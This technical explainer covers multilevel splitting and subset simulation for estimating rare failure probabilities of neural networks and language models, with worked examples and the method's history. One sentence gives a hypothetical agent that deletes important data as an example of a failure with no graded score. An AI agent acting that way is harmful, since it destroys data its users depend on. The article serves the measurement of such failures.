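# Multilevel splitting and subset simulation for neural network failure probabilities

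## What is a failure probability, and why is a small one hard to measure?

A failure probability is the chance that an input or system run drawn from a stated distribution produces a specified failure. Multilevel splitting is a statistical method for estimating this probability when the failure is so rare that ordinary random sampling would hardly ever produce it. Structural engineers call their version subset simulation. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) introduced that version and tested it on a model of a five-storey building under random ground motion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks, where the rare event is a wrong answer.

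### A network, an input distribution, a score

Our running example is a small neural network that reads images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey pixels. The network in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) has two layers of 20 units and gets about 95% of test digits right. We take an image that it reads correctly, say a 7, and add a small random amount to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. How often does the network now give a different digit?

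The input distribution here is the clean 7 plus its random noise. To say what counts as failure, look at how the network answers. It computes ten numbers, one per digit, and answers with the digit whose number is largest. Call these numbers z₀ to z₉. The margin is the highest number that the network gives to any wrong digit, minus the number that it gives to 7:

s(x) = max(zᵢ(x) over all i ≠ 7) − z₇(x)

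The network classifies the image as a 7 when s(x) is negative. When s(x) is zero or above, some other digit ranks at least as high as 7, and the network has failed. (An exact tie has probability zero for practical purposes.) The failure event F is the set of noisy images with s(x) ≥ 0, and the failure probability p is the chance that a random noisy image is in F. A function like s, which rises towards failure and reaches a set threshold exactly when failure occurs, is called a score function.

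Engineers used the same form much earlier. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015), the score is a response such as the displacement of a roof, and failure means that the response exceeds a critical value. Language model failures can also take this form, with either the response or the prompt as the source of randomness. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, fix the prompt and let the model pick its words at random. A learned evaluator scores the response, and a score at or above a threshold is a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, draw the prompt at random and have the model always choose its top-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). Failure means that the model chooses one particular token, so the score is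 again a margin, here between tokens instead of digits.

Some failures have no obvious score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that either deleted important data or did not. A score of 1 or 0 doesn't show how close the agent came to failure, and splitting needs that information. The margin does show it, since −0.2 is closer to failure than −9.

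### How often, and out of what?

Suppose a system is used a million times a day and each use fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it passes 99.9%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in a footnote but equates the chance of a failure with the expected count, an approximation that is inaccurate once the count is as large as one. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the same system would fail about once in a hundred days. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that Liu and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would produce about 2,500 failures a day.

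A developer would want to know before release which of these cases applies, but an ordinary test is too small to tell them apart. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. Even ten thousand runs would produce no failures 99% of the time if the failure probability were 10⁻⁶, and 99.99% of the time if it were 10⁻⁸.

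All of these probabilities depend on the chosen input distribution. Doubling σ in the digit example changes the network's failure probability, possibly by orders of magnitude. We can infer very little about failures on smudged ink or tilted scans from a probability of 10⁻⁶ under independent pixel noise. Zuev notes that in engineering the distributions usually come from test data, expert opinion or the literature, and each of those can be wrong. Jones and colleagues list a mismatch between test queries and deployment queries as one reason why evaluations miss failures, and data from a beta test only partly fixes this, because usage changes over time. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

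The dependence on the input distribution is most serious when someone is looking for failures on purpose, because an attacker does not draw noise at random. Webb and colleagues concede that the failing inputs an attacker would use may lie in a region that has probability zero under the input distribution. For such cases, they suggest measuring the distance to the nearest failing input.

Formal verification, like an attack, concerns whether any input in a given region produces a failure, but it tries to prove mathematically that none does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which a verification problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. For the digit example, the input condition might be that no pixel moves by more than some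 ε. (Bell-curve noise has no such limit, so the verifier needs a bounded region instead.) The tool then proves the property, produces a counterexample or runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. A successful proof is stronger than any estimate because it covers every input in the region. A counterexample is much less informative, because the verdict is the same whether the failing images fill a tenth of the region or a billionth of it. Webb and colleagues wanted a probability to fill this gap.

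*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction for vehicles and other physical systems. It separates finding a failure from estimating the probability of failure, which matters for acceptance and certification.

### Counting failures

The obvious way to estimate p, called plain Monte Carlo, is to draw N independent noisy images, run the network on each, and report the share on which it fails. On average, this gives exactly p.

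Each draw contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The square of such a variable is the variable itself, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

For small p, the relative error from N random draws is close to 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means N = 10⁸ draws. Webb and colleagues report that running 5 million draws through an image network with about 2 million parameters took around an hour. At that speed, 10⁸ draws take about 20 hours for one image and one level of noise.

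The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. A grid over the space of images would need 2⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with 237 digits, even with only two values per pixel. Plain Monte Carlo needs no grid, and Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check other methods. But it is very slow when failures are rare, and they often are. The reliability literature deals with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, as do Parulekar and Liu.

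If no failure appears in N runs, the estimate is zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but the test still gives an upper bound. If the failure probability is p, all N runs pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after N clean runs, one can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of 3" in drug development, where it bounds the risk of a side effect that no trial patient showed. After a million clean runs, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would allow three failures a day in the system above.

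Chance can also make the estimate much too high. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁷ and a tester makes a million runs. The tester has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing at least one failure, and would then report a probability at least ten times too high.

Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It corrects for the change by giving each failing sample a weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. In the digit example, the proposal might add noise biased towards the strokes of a 1. A failing image that is ten thousand times likelier under the proposal then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The sum of the weights divided by the total number of draws is still correct on average, provided that the proposal can produce every failing input that the original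 distribution can. A good proposal is hard to choose. The ideal one is the original distribution restricted to the failures, but this is generally out of reach because writing it down in full requires knowing p. A poor proposal can give badly wrong estimates. If the network also misreads some noisy 7s as 9s, and the proposal hardly ever produces those images, most runs will miss them and give estimates that are too low, while an occasional run will include one with a very large weight and give an estimate that is far too high. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage.

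### A product of larger probabilities

Splitting keeps the original distribution and instead breaks the event into more likely steps. Zuev illustrates this with coin flips. Twenty heads in a row has probability 1/2²⁰, a little under one in a million, so it would take about a million rounds of twenty flips to see it once. But the run can be broken into a head on the first flip, then a head on the second given a head on the first, and so on, and each of these steps has probability one half.

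For the noisy digit the steps are levels of the margin. Choose rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆, where L₆ = 0 is failure itself, and let Fₖ be the event that the margin is at or above Lₖ. Any image that passes a level has passed all the lower ones, so the events are nested, and the failure probability factorises:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅)

The product of the conditional probabilities equals the failure probability exactly for any choice of levels, because each factor is P(Fₖ) divided by P(Fₖ₋₁) and every term cancels except the last. With six levels placed so that each factor is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁶.

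Six events of probability 0.1 are much easier to measure than one of probability 10⁻⁶ because each of them happens often. A thousand samples contain about a hundred that pass, which is enough to estimate the factor to within about 10%. If the same thousand samples were used to look for the 10⁻⁶ event directly, nearly all of them would add only to the denominator of the estimate, because they would not fail. With N samples per level, the Monte Carlo formula gives each factor a relative error of 3/√N. For independent estimates the squares of the relative errors approximately add, so the product of the six factors has a relative error of about √54/√N. Reducing that to 10% takes 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in all, compared with 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo.

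That calculation is too optimistic because it assumes we can draw independent samples from each conditional distribution. This is easy for the first level. But the last level requires noisy images that have already passed the fifth, and only one random image in 100,000 does. Drawing random images and discarding the rest would take more than 10⁸ draws for that level alone.

The usual remedy is a Markov chain, a sequence of random moves in which each step depends only on the current position. The chain starts from an image that has passed the level, and each step changes the pixels slightly at random to produce a candidate. If the candidate's margin falls below the level, the chain stays at the current image. Otherwise, it always moves if the candidate is at least as probable as the current image under the input distribution. If the candidate is less probable, the chain moves with a chance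 equal to the candidate's probability divided by the current image's. This simple version assumes that a change and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed. Images that follow the conditional distribution before a step still follow it afterwards, so a tester can copy the few images that passed a level and run the chain from each copy until the results are effectively fresh samples.

The samples move slowly, since each image differs only a little from the one before, and every step requires a run of the network. For digits, Webb and colleagues kept 10,000 samples and moved each of them up to 1,000 steps per level. At p = 10⁻⁶, with five rounds of moves, that comes to about 50 million runs, half as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. The savings grow as failures become rarer, because each time p falls by a factor of ten, plain Monte Carlo needs ten times as many runs while splitting needs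 one more level. At p = 10⁻¹², plain Monte Carlo needs 10¹⁴ runs and splitting needs roughly 10⁸.

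## How does a splitting run work, step by step?

A splitting run keeps N samples at a time, which the literature calls particles, and moves them towards failure one level after another. The six levels of the digit example were simply assumed. A tester with a new network would not know which margin one noisy image in ten exceeds, or one in a hundred. Adaptive multilevel splitting gets round this by setting each level from the scores of the current particles. Subset simulation normally does the same. For a score that reaches zero at failure, the algorithm that Webb and colleagues used has these steps:

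1. Draw N particles independently from the input distribution and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Compute the score of every particle and sort the particles by score.
3. Set the next level so that a chosen fraction p₀ of the particles, say the top tenth, reaches it. If this level would lie above zero, use zero.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles at or above the level.
5. If the level is zero, stop. The running estimate is the estimate of p.
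6. Otherwise, discard the particles below the level and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
7. Move each copy M times with a Markov kernel, which is the name for a rule that makes random steps like those of the Markov chain for the digit images. Return to step 2.

Unless particles tie, the share in step 4 equals p₀ in every round but the last, so after K levels the estimate is p₀^(K−1) times the last share. With p₀ = 0.1, the number of rounds determines the estimate's order of magnitude and the last share determines its digits.

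### A normal variable with failure above 4.75

Suppose that the input is one number X from the standard normal distribution, that the score is X itself, and that failure means X > 4.75. (The failure threshold is now 4.75 instead of zero.) The exact failure probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, so we can check the method against it. With p₀ = 0.1 and a very large population, the levels would be:

| Level | Value of X | Chance that X exceeds it | Distance from the previous level |
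|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10⁻¹ | – |
| 2 | 2.33 | 10⁻² | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10⁻³ | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.55 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.49 |

In the sixth round, the top tenth of the particles would start at 4.753, just past the failure threshold of 4.75, so the level is 4.75 and a fraction 0.102 of the particles reaches it. The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.102, or 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The levels vary between real runs. With 1,000 particles, the first level lands within about 0.05 of 1.28 in two runs out of three.

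Suppose a run has ten particles and p₀ is 0.2, so that two survive each round. The ten draws, sorted, are 1.41, 0.97, 0.62, 0.33, 0.10, −0.18, −0.45, −0.71, −1.06 and −1.62. Subset simulation places the level halfway between the lowest-scoring survivor, at 0.97, and the next particle, at 0.62, which gives 0.80. (Webb and colleagues use the lowest-scoring survivor's score.) The running estimate is now 0.2. As Zuev points out, the two survivors already follow the distribution that the next round needs, because a normal draw that exceeds 0.80 is a draw from the normal distribution restricted to values above 0.80.

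The run now copies the survivors until there are ten particles again, say five at 1.41 and five at 0.97. They have only two distinct values, so they are useless until they move. The first proposed move for a particle at 0.97 might be to 0.55, which is below the level, so the particle stays. The second might be to 1.30, which is above the level but less probable under the normal curve, so the particle moves there with probability exp(−(1.30² − 0.97²)/2), or 69%. After enough such moves, the ten particles might be at 2.05, 1.66, 1.48, 1.31, 1.22, 1.15, 1.02, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.83.

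The second level is halfway between 1.66 and 1.48, at 1.57, and the running estimate falls to 0.04. The true chance that X exceeds 1.57 is 0.058, so the estimate is already about 30% too low. Ten particles are far too few for a reliable estimate. At p₀ = 0.2, the run would need seven more levels to reach 4.75.

### Fixed or adaptive levels

A tester can also fix the levels in advance and only count how many particles pass each one, which makes the algorithm simpler. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, object that choosing the levels requires knowing enough about the system. In the normal example, five evenly spaced levels at 0.95, 1.90, 2.85, 3.80 and 4.75 give level probabilities of 0.17, 0.17, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.014. With 100 particles, none would pass the last level in about one run in four, even if every particle were an independent draw,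 and the estimate would be zero.

If the particles at each level were independent, the best levels would be those with equal level probabilities. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that for large N, adaptive levels are as accurate as fixed levels placed this way. Adaptive levels also require sorting the particles, which takes little compute compared with running a large network. Cérou and Guyader also attach a random number to each particle to break ties, which arise whenever a copy fails to move.

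Fixed levels make sense when each one marks a meaningful stage of failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) simulates wireless networks that degrade, breach their service agreement and then fail to recover. With a level at each stage, the level probabilities show where the network is most vulnerable. Adaptive levels would fall at arbitrary points between the stages.

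### The fraction p₀, the population N and the number of moves M

A small p₀ gives few levels, but each new population descends from few survivors. At p₀ = 0.01 the normal example needs three levels, but a population of 1,000 shrinks to ten particles at each of the first two. At p₀ = 0.75, which Cérou and Guyader call typical in practice, the example needs 48 levels, each with its own round of moves. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) reports that 0.1, the value in Au and Beck's original paper, is close to the best for a given total number of samples.

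Webb and colleagues also chose p₀ = 0.1, after experiments on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. In theory a larger p₀ reduces the variance of the estimate, but in their tests it introduced a bias unless M was also large. At p₀ = 0.1, moving each particle 1,000 times instead of 100 made little difference. Using 100,000 particles instead of 1,000 didn't matter either, which suggests that imperfect moves limited the accuracy more than the number of particles did. These results come from a very small input space, and images needed more moves.

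Memory can also limit N. A run can evaluate all the particles in one batch, but it must do the moves and levels in sequence. Webb and colleagues used only 300 particles for their largest network because a bigger batch did not fit in memory. At p₀ = 0.1, that leaves 30 survivors per level.

Most of the network runs go to moving particles, and the number of moves differs greatly between methods. Webb and colleagues move every particle M times and keep only its final position. Standard subset simulation starts a chain from each survivor and keeps every state along it, so at p₀ = 0.1 each survivor produces nine new particles in nine moves. With 10,000 particles and six levels, this takes 10,000 + 5 × 9,000 = 55,000 runs of the network, against about 50 million with 1,000 moves per particle. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a recent adaptation of subset simulation to neural networks,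 counts runs as standard subset simulation does and reports about 10⁵ samples for a probability of 10⁻⁵, where plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁷. But neighbouring states in a chain are similar, so 10,000 of them give less information than 10,000 independent samples, and how much less depends on the kernel.

### Replacing one particle at a time

The last-particle algorithm discards only the lowest-scoring particle at each step. In the population of ten above, the first level would be −1.62. The run would delete that particle, copy one of the other nine, move the copy while keeping it above −1.62, and multiply the estimate by 0.9. The next level would be −1.06 unless the new particle landed below it. With N particles and J replacements before the lowest score reaches failure, the estimate is

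(1 − 1/N)^J

so the only random quantity in it is J. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study the general version, which replaces the k lowest particles, and find that k = 1 gives the lowest variance and cost when new particles are independent draws from above the level. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, had already derived the exact distribution of the estimate for k = 1.

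Each replacement multiplies the probability by about 1 − 1/N, so J is close to N × ln(1/p) on average. The normal example with 1,000 particles needs about 13,800 replacements, made one after another. Six rounds at p₀ = 0.1 move fewer particles in total and can move them in parallel, which is a big advantage when running a neural network on a graphics processor.

### When failure is impossible

Suppose that no image in the input distribution can bring the digit network's margin above −0.3. The algorithm can still always set a next level at the lowest score among the top tenth of the particles. The levels might go −2.1, −1.2, −0.7, −0.45, −0.36 and so on, approaching −0.3, while the running estimate of p falls tenfold each time. The level never reaches zero, so the run never ends. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps when p is positive, but the tester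 doesn't know in advance whether it is.

Webb and colleagues therefore added a floor, P_min. When the running estimate drops below it, the run stops and returns zero. The estimate can only fall during a run, so the final estimate would also have been below P_min. In one experiment they set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels to reach at p₀ = 0.1.

A zero from such a run doesn't prove that the network is safe. The run also returns zero if failures exist but are rarer than the floor, or if the particles got stuck in a region without failures. López and Azarbahram give each run a fixed computing budget and return zero if it runs out before the last level. That zero is much weaker evidence of safety, since the run may only have been too short.

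### Restarting a process instead of moving an input

So far, every input has been complete from the start, which Bréhier and colleagues call the static setting. The pixels of a noisy 7 determine its margin, and running the network again gives the same margin, so the kernel has to change the pixels to produce a new particle.

In the dynamic setting, the randomness arrives over time. Suppose a simulated car follows another in traffic, and the score is minus the gap between them in metres, so a collision scores zero. If one drive brings the gap down to 10 metres after 14 seconds, the tester can restart the simulation from that moment as often as they like, with new random behaviour from the other drivers each time. Each continuation is a different drive, but all of them have already reached the level at −10 because they share the first 14 seconds, so the tester doesn't need a kernel to produce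 them.

The fixed-level procedure that López and Azarbahram describe starts many simulations and runs each until it crosses the first level or reaches the time limit. At each crossing, it saves everything the simulator needs to resume. The share of simulations that crossed is the first level probability. The procedure then draws saved states at random until the population is back to full size, continues each with fresh randomness towards the second level, and repeats. The simulator must be able to pause and resume, and its randomness after a restart must be independent of what came before. López and Azarbahram note that the vast majority of communication network simulators meet these requirements. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model's half-written answers, which the model continues.

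A weakness of the restart version is that continuations from the same saved state share whatever makes failure more or less likely from there. If the score is the distance to the car ahead, a 10-metre gap gets the same score whether that car is braking or pulling away, although the gap is far more dangerous when the car is braking. If few simulations cross a level, the next population may depend heavily on which of these states they happened to be in.

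Some problems allow either version. *Rare Event Simulation* describes how subset simulation treats a system's whole history of random inputs as a single point with very many coordinates, which a kernel can then move. Au and Beck used this approach for their five-storey building.

### Failing examples and other output

A run that ends above its floor also produces failures. In the normal example with 1,000 particles, about 100 particles in the last population lie above 4.75. Webb and colleagues copy and move the particles once more at the end, so that all N fail. Each failure is a counterexample that proves the network can fail, even if the estimated probability is badly off.

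The failing particles approximately follow the input distribution restricted to failures, so common kinds of failure appear more often than unusual ones. This isn't true of the failures found by an adversarial attack that looks for the smallest harmful change to an image. Cérou and Guyader use the failing particles to estimate averages over all failures, such as the share of misread 7s that the network takes for a 1. But these particles often descend from the same few earlier particles. If every image that the network misreads as a 9 dropped out at the third level, the final set may contain only 7s misread as 1s.

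The levels and the running estimates together also show how quickly the probability falls as the score rises, so a tester can read off the margin that one image in a thousand exceeds. In the restart version, the saved states are near-failures, and López and Azarbahram suggest starting from them to compare ways of recovering a network before it fails.

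## Where did splitting and subset simulation come from?

Splitting began as a way to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so very few get through in a simulation that follows them one at a time. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Kahn (1948) looked for a compromise between simulating many simple particle histories and simulating fewer, more complicated ones.

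Herman Kahn and T. E. Harris described splitting in 1951. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes their rule. Whenever a particle passes into a more important region, such as one deeper in the shield, the program replaces it with two copies, each with half the weight, and follows them independently.

Suppose a shield has twenty layers and each layer stops half of the neutrons that enter it, so about one neutron in a million gets through. The program starts with 1,000 neutrons of weight 1. About 500 pass the first layer, and each is split into two neutrons of weight ½. These roughly 1,000 neutrons enter the second layer, and so on. About 500 pass the last layer, each with weight 1/2¹⁹. Their total weight divided by the 1,000 starting neutrons is about 1/2²⁰, the correct probability. The program has simulated about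 20,000 entries into a layer. Without splitting, the same work would cover about 10,000 neutrons, and the chance that any of them got through would be about 1%.

Real neutrons also scatter and turn back. Physicists handle these with the reverse of splitting, called Russian roulette. When a neutron moves back into a less important region, the program deletes it with probability ½ and doubles its weight if it survives. The expected weight stays the same, so the estimate is still correct on average, and the program spends less time on neutrons that will probably never get out. All particles in the noisy-digit run are at the same level and would carry the same weight, so the running estimate takes the place of individual weights.

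### Packets lost from a full buffer

Telecommunications engineers had a similar problem with queues. Packets of data wait in a buffer of limited size, and the network drops any packet that arrives when the buffer is full. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1996) gave the standard of the time as a packet loss probability of at most 10⁻⁹.

Importance sampling was the main way to simulate such losses. Engineers simulated a network with heavier traffic and weighted the results to correct for the change. The heavier traffic had to make overflows common while still making them happen the way real ones do. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), a later paper with the same main title, describes standard recipes for choosing the traffic that do much worse than plain Monte Carlo on some problems. Rare paths with enormous weights cause these failures,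 which may not show in the output until the simulation has run for a very long time.

In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano published a method called RESTART, which seemed to need much less theory. It saves the state of the simulated network when the queue crosses a threshold and starts several continuations from there. RESTART does this at every upward crossing, even if the path has reached that threshold before. Kahn and Harris had already mentioned both this version and a simpler one, which splits a path only the first time it reaches each threshold. The Villén-Altamiranos also wrote a software package for RESTART, but Glasserman and his co-authors found that the method still lacked a thorough analysis.

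Glasserman and colleagues proved that the efficient number of continuations to make at each level is R = 1/p, where p is the chance that a path which has reached one level reaches the next before the queue empties. Each level multiplies the expected number of live paths by Rp. If Rp is above 1, the number of paths and the computing time grow exponentially, and if Rp is below 1, the paths tend to die out. The proof uses results from Harris's later book on branching processes, which are models of populations whose members leave random numbers of offspring. Kahn and Harris's rule of making two copies fits a level probability of one half.

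For k levels and R = 1/p, the squared relative error of a single run is k(1 − p). With six levels and p = 0.1, this is 5.4, so averaging 540 runs brings the relative error down to 10%. Each run simulates about sixty stretches of path between levels, so the 540 runs simulate about 32,400. The noisy digit estimate, a product of six independent factors, needed the same number of samples.

Glasserman and colleagues tested this on a small queueing network whose true answer they could compute by solving linear equations. The chance that a queue reached 40 jobs before the system emptied was 5.68 × 10⁻¹³, and the best number of continuations was about 4.1. Each setting got about 500 seconds on a workstation:

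| Continuations per arrival | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 5.44 × 10⁻¹³ | 15.7% |
| 4 | 5.49 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.40 × 10⁻¹³ | 10% |
| 6 | 4.92 × 10⁻¹³ | 33% |
| 7 | 1.52 × 10⁻¹² | 131% |

Using one continuation too many or too few did little harm here, but being off by two or three made the result poor or useless. The best number is rarely whole, so the program can pick at random between the two nearest whole numbers. In a variant where the ideal was 2.33, always using 2 continuations gave an error of 20.2%, while using 3 a third of the time and 2 otherwise reduced it to 6.3%. A run that refills its population to N particles at every level, like the one for the noisy digit, avoids this choice.

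The researchers also saved time by stopping paths that had fallen far below their starting level. Unlike Russian roulette, this biases the estimate, because a few of those paths would have recovered and the program adds no weight to make up for them. Glasserman and colleagues calculated the bias for a simple queue with twenty levels. Stopping paths after a fall of five levels made the estimate 19% too low on average, while stopping them after a fall of ten made it 0.4% too low.

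### When the levels point the wrong way

Choosing the levels badly did more damage. Glasserman and colleagues simulated two queues, where jobs that leave the first join the second. The rare event was that the second queue reached a given length before the system emptied, and they defined the levels by the length of the second queue, as most people would.

This worked well when the second queue was the slower one. For a length of 100, the true probability was 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ and the estimate was 9.73 × 10⁻³¹. When they made the first queue the slower one, the true probability was 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ and the estimate was 7.85 × 10⁻³², forty times too low. The same levels had given an estimate within 1% of the truth at a length of 20, so accuracy on a less rare event did not guarantee accuracy on the rarer one.

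This happens because, when the first queue is slower, the second usually overflows after a long backlog builds up in the first and drains into it. The paths that lead to overflow therefore have a long first queue when they pass the halfway level. But most paths that reach that level have a short first queue, and the program copies mostly those. The score gives both kinds of path the same value, just as a 10-metre gap gets the same score whether or not the car ahead is braking.

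Glasserman and colleagues derived a formula for how much such differences increase the error when there are two levels. Suppose a run starts ten paths and makes ten continuations of each one that reaches the first level, and the average chance of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1. If all paths that reach the first level have the same chance of reaching the second, the squared relative error of one run is 1.8. If one in ten of them is certain to reach the second level and the rest have no chance, the average chance is still 0.1, but the squared relative error is 9.9. Ten independent draws of plain Monte Carlo would give the same error, so copying paths gives no improvement in this case.

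Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) showed in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that levels should follow the most likely route to the rare event, however many levels there are. Large deviations theory describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink and how those events most probably come about. Importance sampling users need it too, so splitting lost part of its apparent advantage. Glasserman and colleagues also found that splitting often falls short of the theoretical best even with suitable levels. *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* is more favourable to splitting. For processes that must reach a rare set before a forbidden one, it gives an efficient splitting scheme that relies on large deviations analysis alone, while importance sampling sometimes needs further corrections.

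### Buildings under random loads

Structural engineers want to know how likely a random load is to push a building or a dam past some limit. One of their standard tools, the first-order reliability method, estimates this probability without simulating failures. It represents each uncertain quantity by a standard normal variable and finds the most probable failing combination, which is the one closest to the origin. It then treats the boundary between safe and failing combinations as a flat surface through that point. If the point is at distance β from the origin, the estimate is the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds β, so a distance of 4.75 gives 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. A second-order version accounts for the boundary's curvature. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, note that both versions need extending when failure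 can happen in several separate ways, because they approximate the boundary around only one point.

Describing a 30-second earthquake takes 1,500 variables if the ground's motion changes at random every fiftieth of a second. Suppose failure means that the sum of their squares, a crude measure of the energy of the shaking, exceeds 1,500. About half of all random earthquakes would then cause failure. But the nearest failing point is √1,500, or about 38.7, from the origin, so the first-order method gives a probability of about 10⁻³²⁸. This is an extreme case, because the boundary curves around the origin in every direction. The method can also be wrong when boundaries are flat if failure can happen at any moment, because a simple elastic structure has a flat boundary for each of the 1,500 instants, each with its own nearest point.

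Importance sampling has trouble with so many variables because the weight of a sample is a product of 1,500 ratios, one for each variable. Suppose the proposal makes the shaking slightly stronger by raising the standard deviation of every variable from 1 to 1.1. The average weight should be 1, and the average squared weight for a single variable is 1.015. For all 1,500 variables, the average squared weight is 1.015 to the power of 1,500, or about 10¹⁰. Estimating the average weight to within 10% would then take about 10¹² simulated earthquakes. Proposals that change only a few directions can avoid this, but the engineer has to know which directions matter.

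*Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* dealt with both difficulties by introducing intermediate failures. If a building fails when its roof moves by 30 centimetres, the intermediate events might be movements of 12, 19 and 25 centimetres. Au and Beck needed no weights because they drew every sample from the original distribution of earthquakes, restricted to those that move the roof past the level.

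Suppose an engineer simulates 500 random earthquakes and keeps the 50 that move the roof most. Each of these seeds starts a Markov chain of nine slightly altered earthquakes, which brings the population back to 500. The 50 worst of these 500 become the next seeds.

Reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes four levels, or 500 + 3 × 450 = 1,850 simulations of the building. The relative error would be about 27% if the samples were independent, but it is larger because neighbouring earthquakes in a chain resemble each other. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 139,000 simulations for a 27% error, and with 1,850 it would produce no failures 83% of the time. The usual Markov moves are also inefficient with this many variables, so Au and Beck used a modified sampler that proposes changes one component at a time.

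They tried the method on two structures, computing the chance that the response would leave its safe range at any time during the shaking. One was a linear oscillator, a weight on a damped spring, driven by white noise, a force with no memory from one moment to the next. The other was the five-storey building, whose storeys do not simply spring back after a strong push, so its response depends on all the shaking so far. Au and Beck describe the method as robust to the number of uncertain variables, and it treats the building as a black box that turns an earthquake into a movement of the roof. However, Breitung later found shapes of failure region for which the estimate doesn't approach the true probability.

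### The two lines meet

An earthquake unfolds in time, like the journey of a neutron or a packet, but Au and Beck's Markov chains treat each earthquake as a whole. In *Reliability estimation for dynamical systems subject to stochastic excitation using subset simulation*, Ching, Au and Beck (2005) instead follow each simulated response until it first reaches the intermediate level, then split it into several continuations with new random shaking. This is in effect RESTART applied to buildings, and it needs no Markov chain.

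Continuations of a response can't change anything that was fixed at its start. If the stiffness of the concrete is also uncertain, all continuations of one response have the same stiffness, whereas a Markov chain can change it.

Statisticians then took up both kinds of problem. Cérou and Guyader's 2007 paper brought adaptive levels to processes that unfold in time and proved results about their accuracy. In 2011 Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber studied fixed random inputs with the last-particle algorithm, which they also used to find the level exceeded with a given probability. For example, a dam designer may want the flood height for an acceptable probability of, say, 10⁻⁴ a year. With 100 particles, the algorithm estimates this height by replacing the lowest particle 917 times, since 0.99⁹¹⁷ is just under 10⁻⁴, and reporting the level reached.

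OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of a software library for uncertainty calculations, presents the work of Kahn and Harris, of Glasserman and his co-authors, and of Au and Beck as variants that different scientific communities proposed. These variants differ mainly in how they produce new samples, whether they fix the number of copies or the size of the population, and what they call things:

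| Term | Radiation shielding | Telecommunications | Structural reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | Particle history | Path | Sample |
| Score | Importance of a region | Queue length | Limit-state function |
| Level | Edge of a more important region | Threshold | Intermediate failure event, or subset |
| Level probability | Chance of crossing into the next region | Success probability | Conditional failure probability |
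| Particles that pass a level | Particles to split | Paths to split | Seeds |
| Producing new particles | Splitting | Splitting, or RESTART | Growing Markov chains from the seeds |

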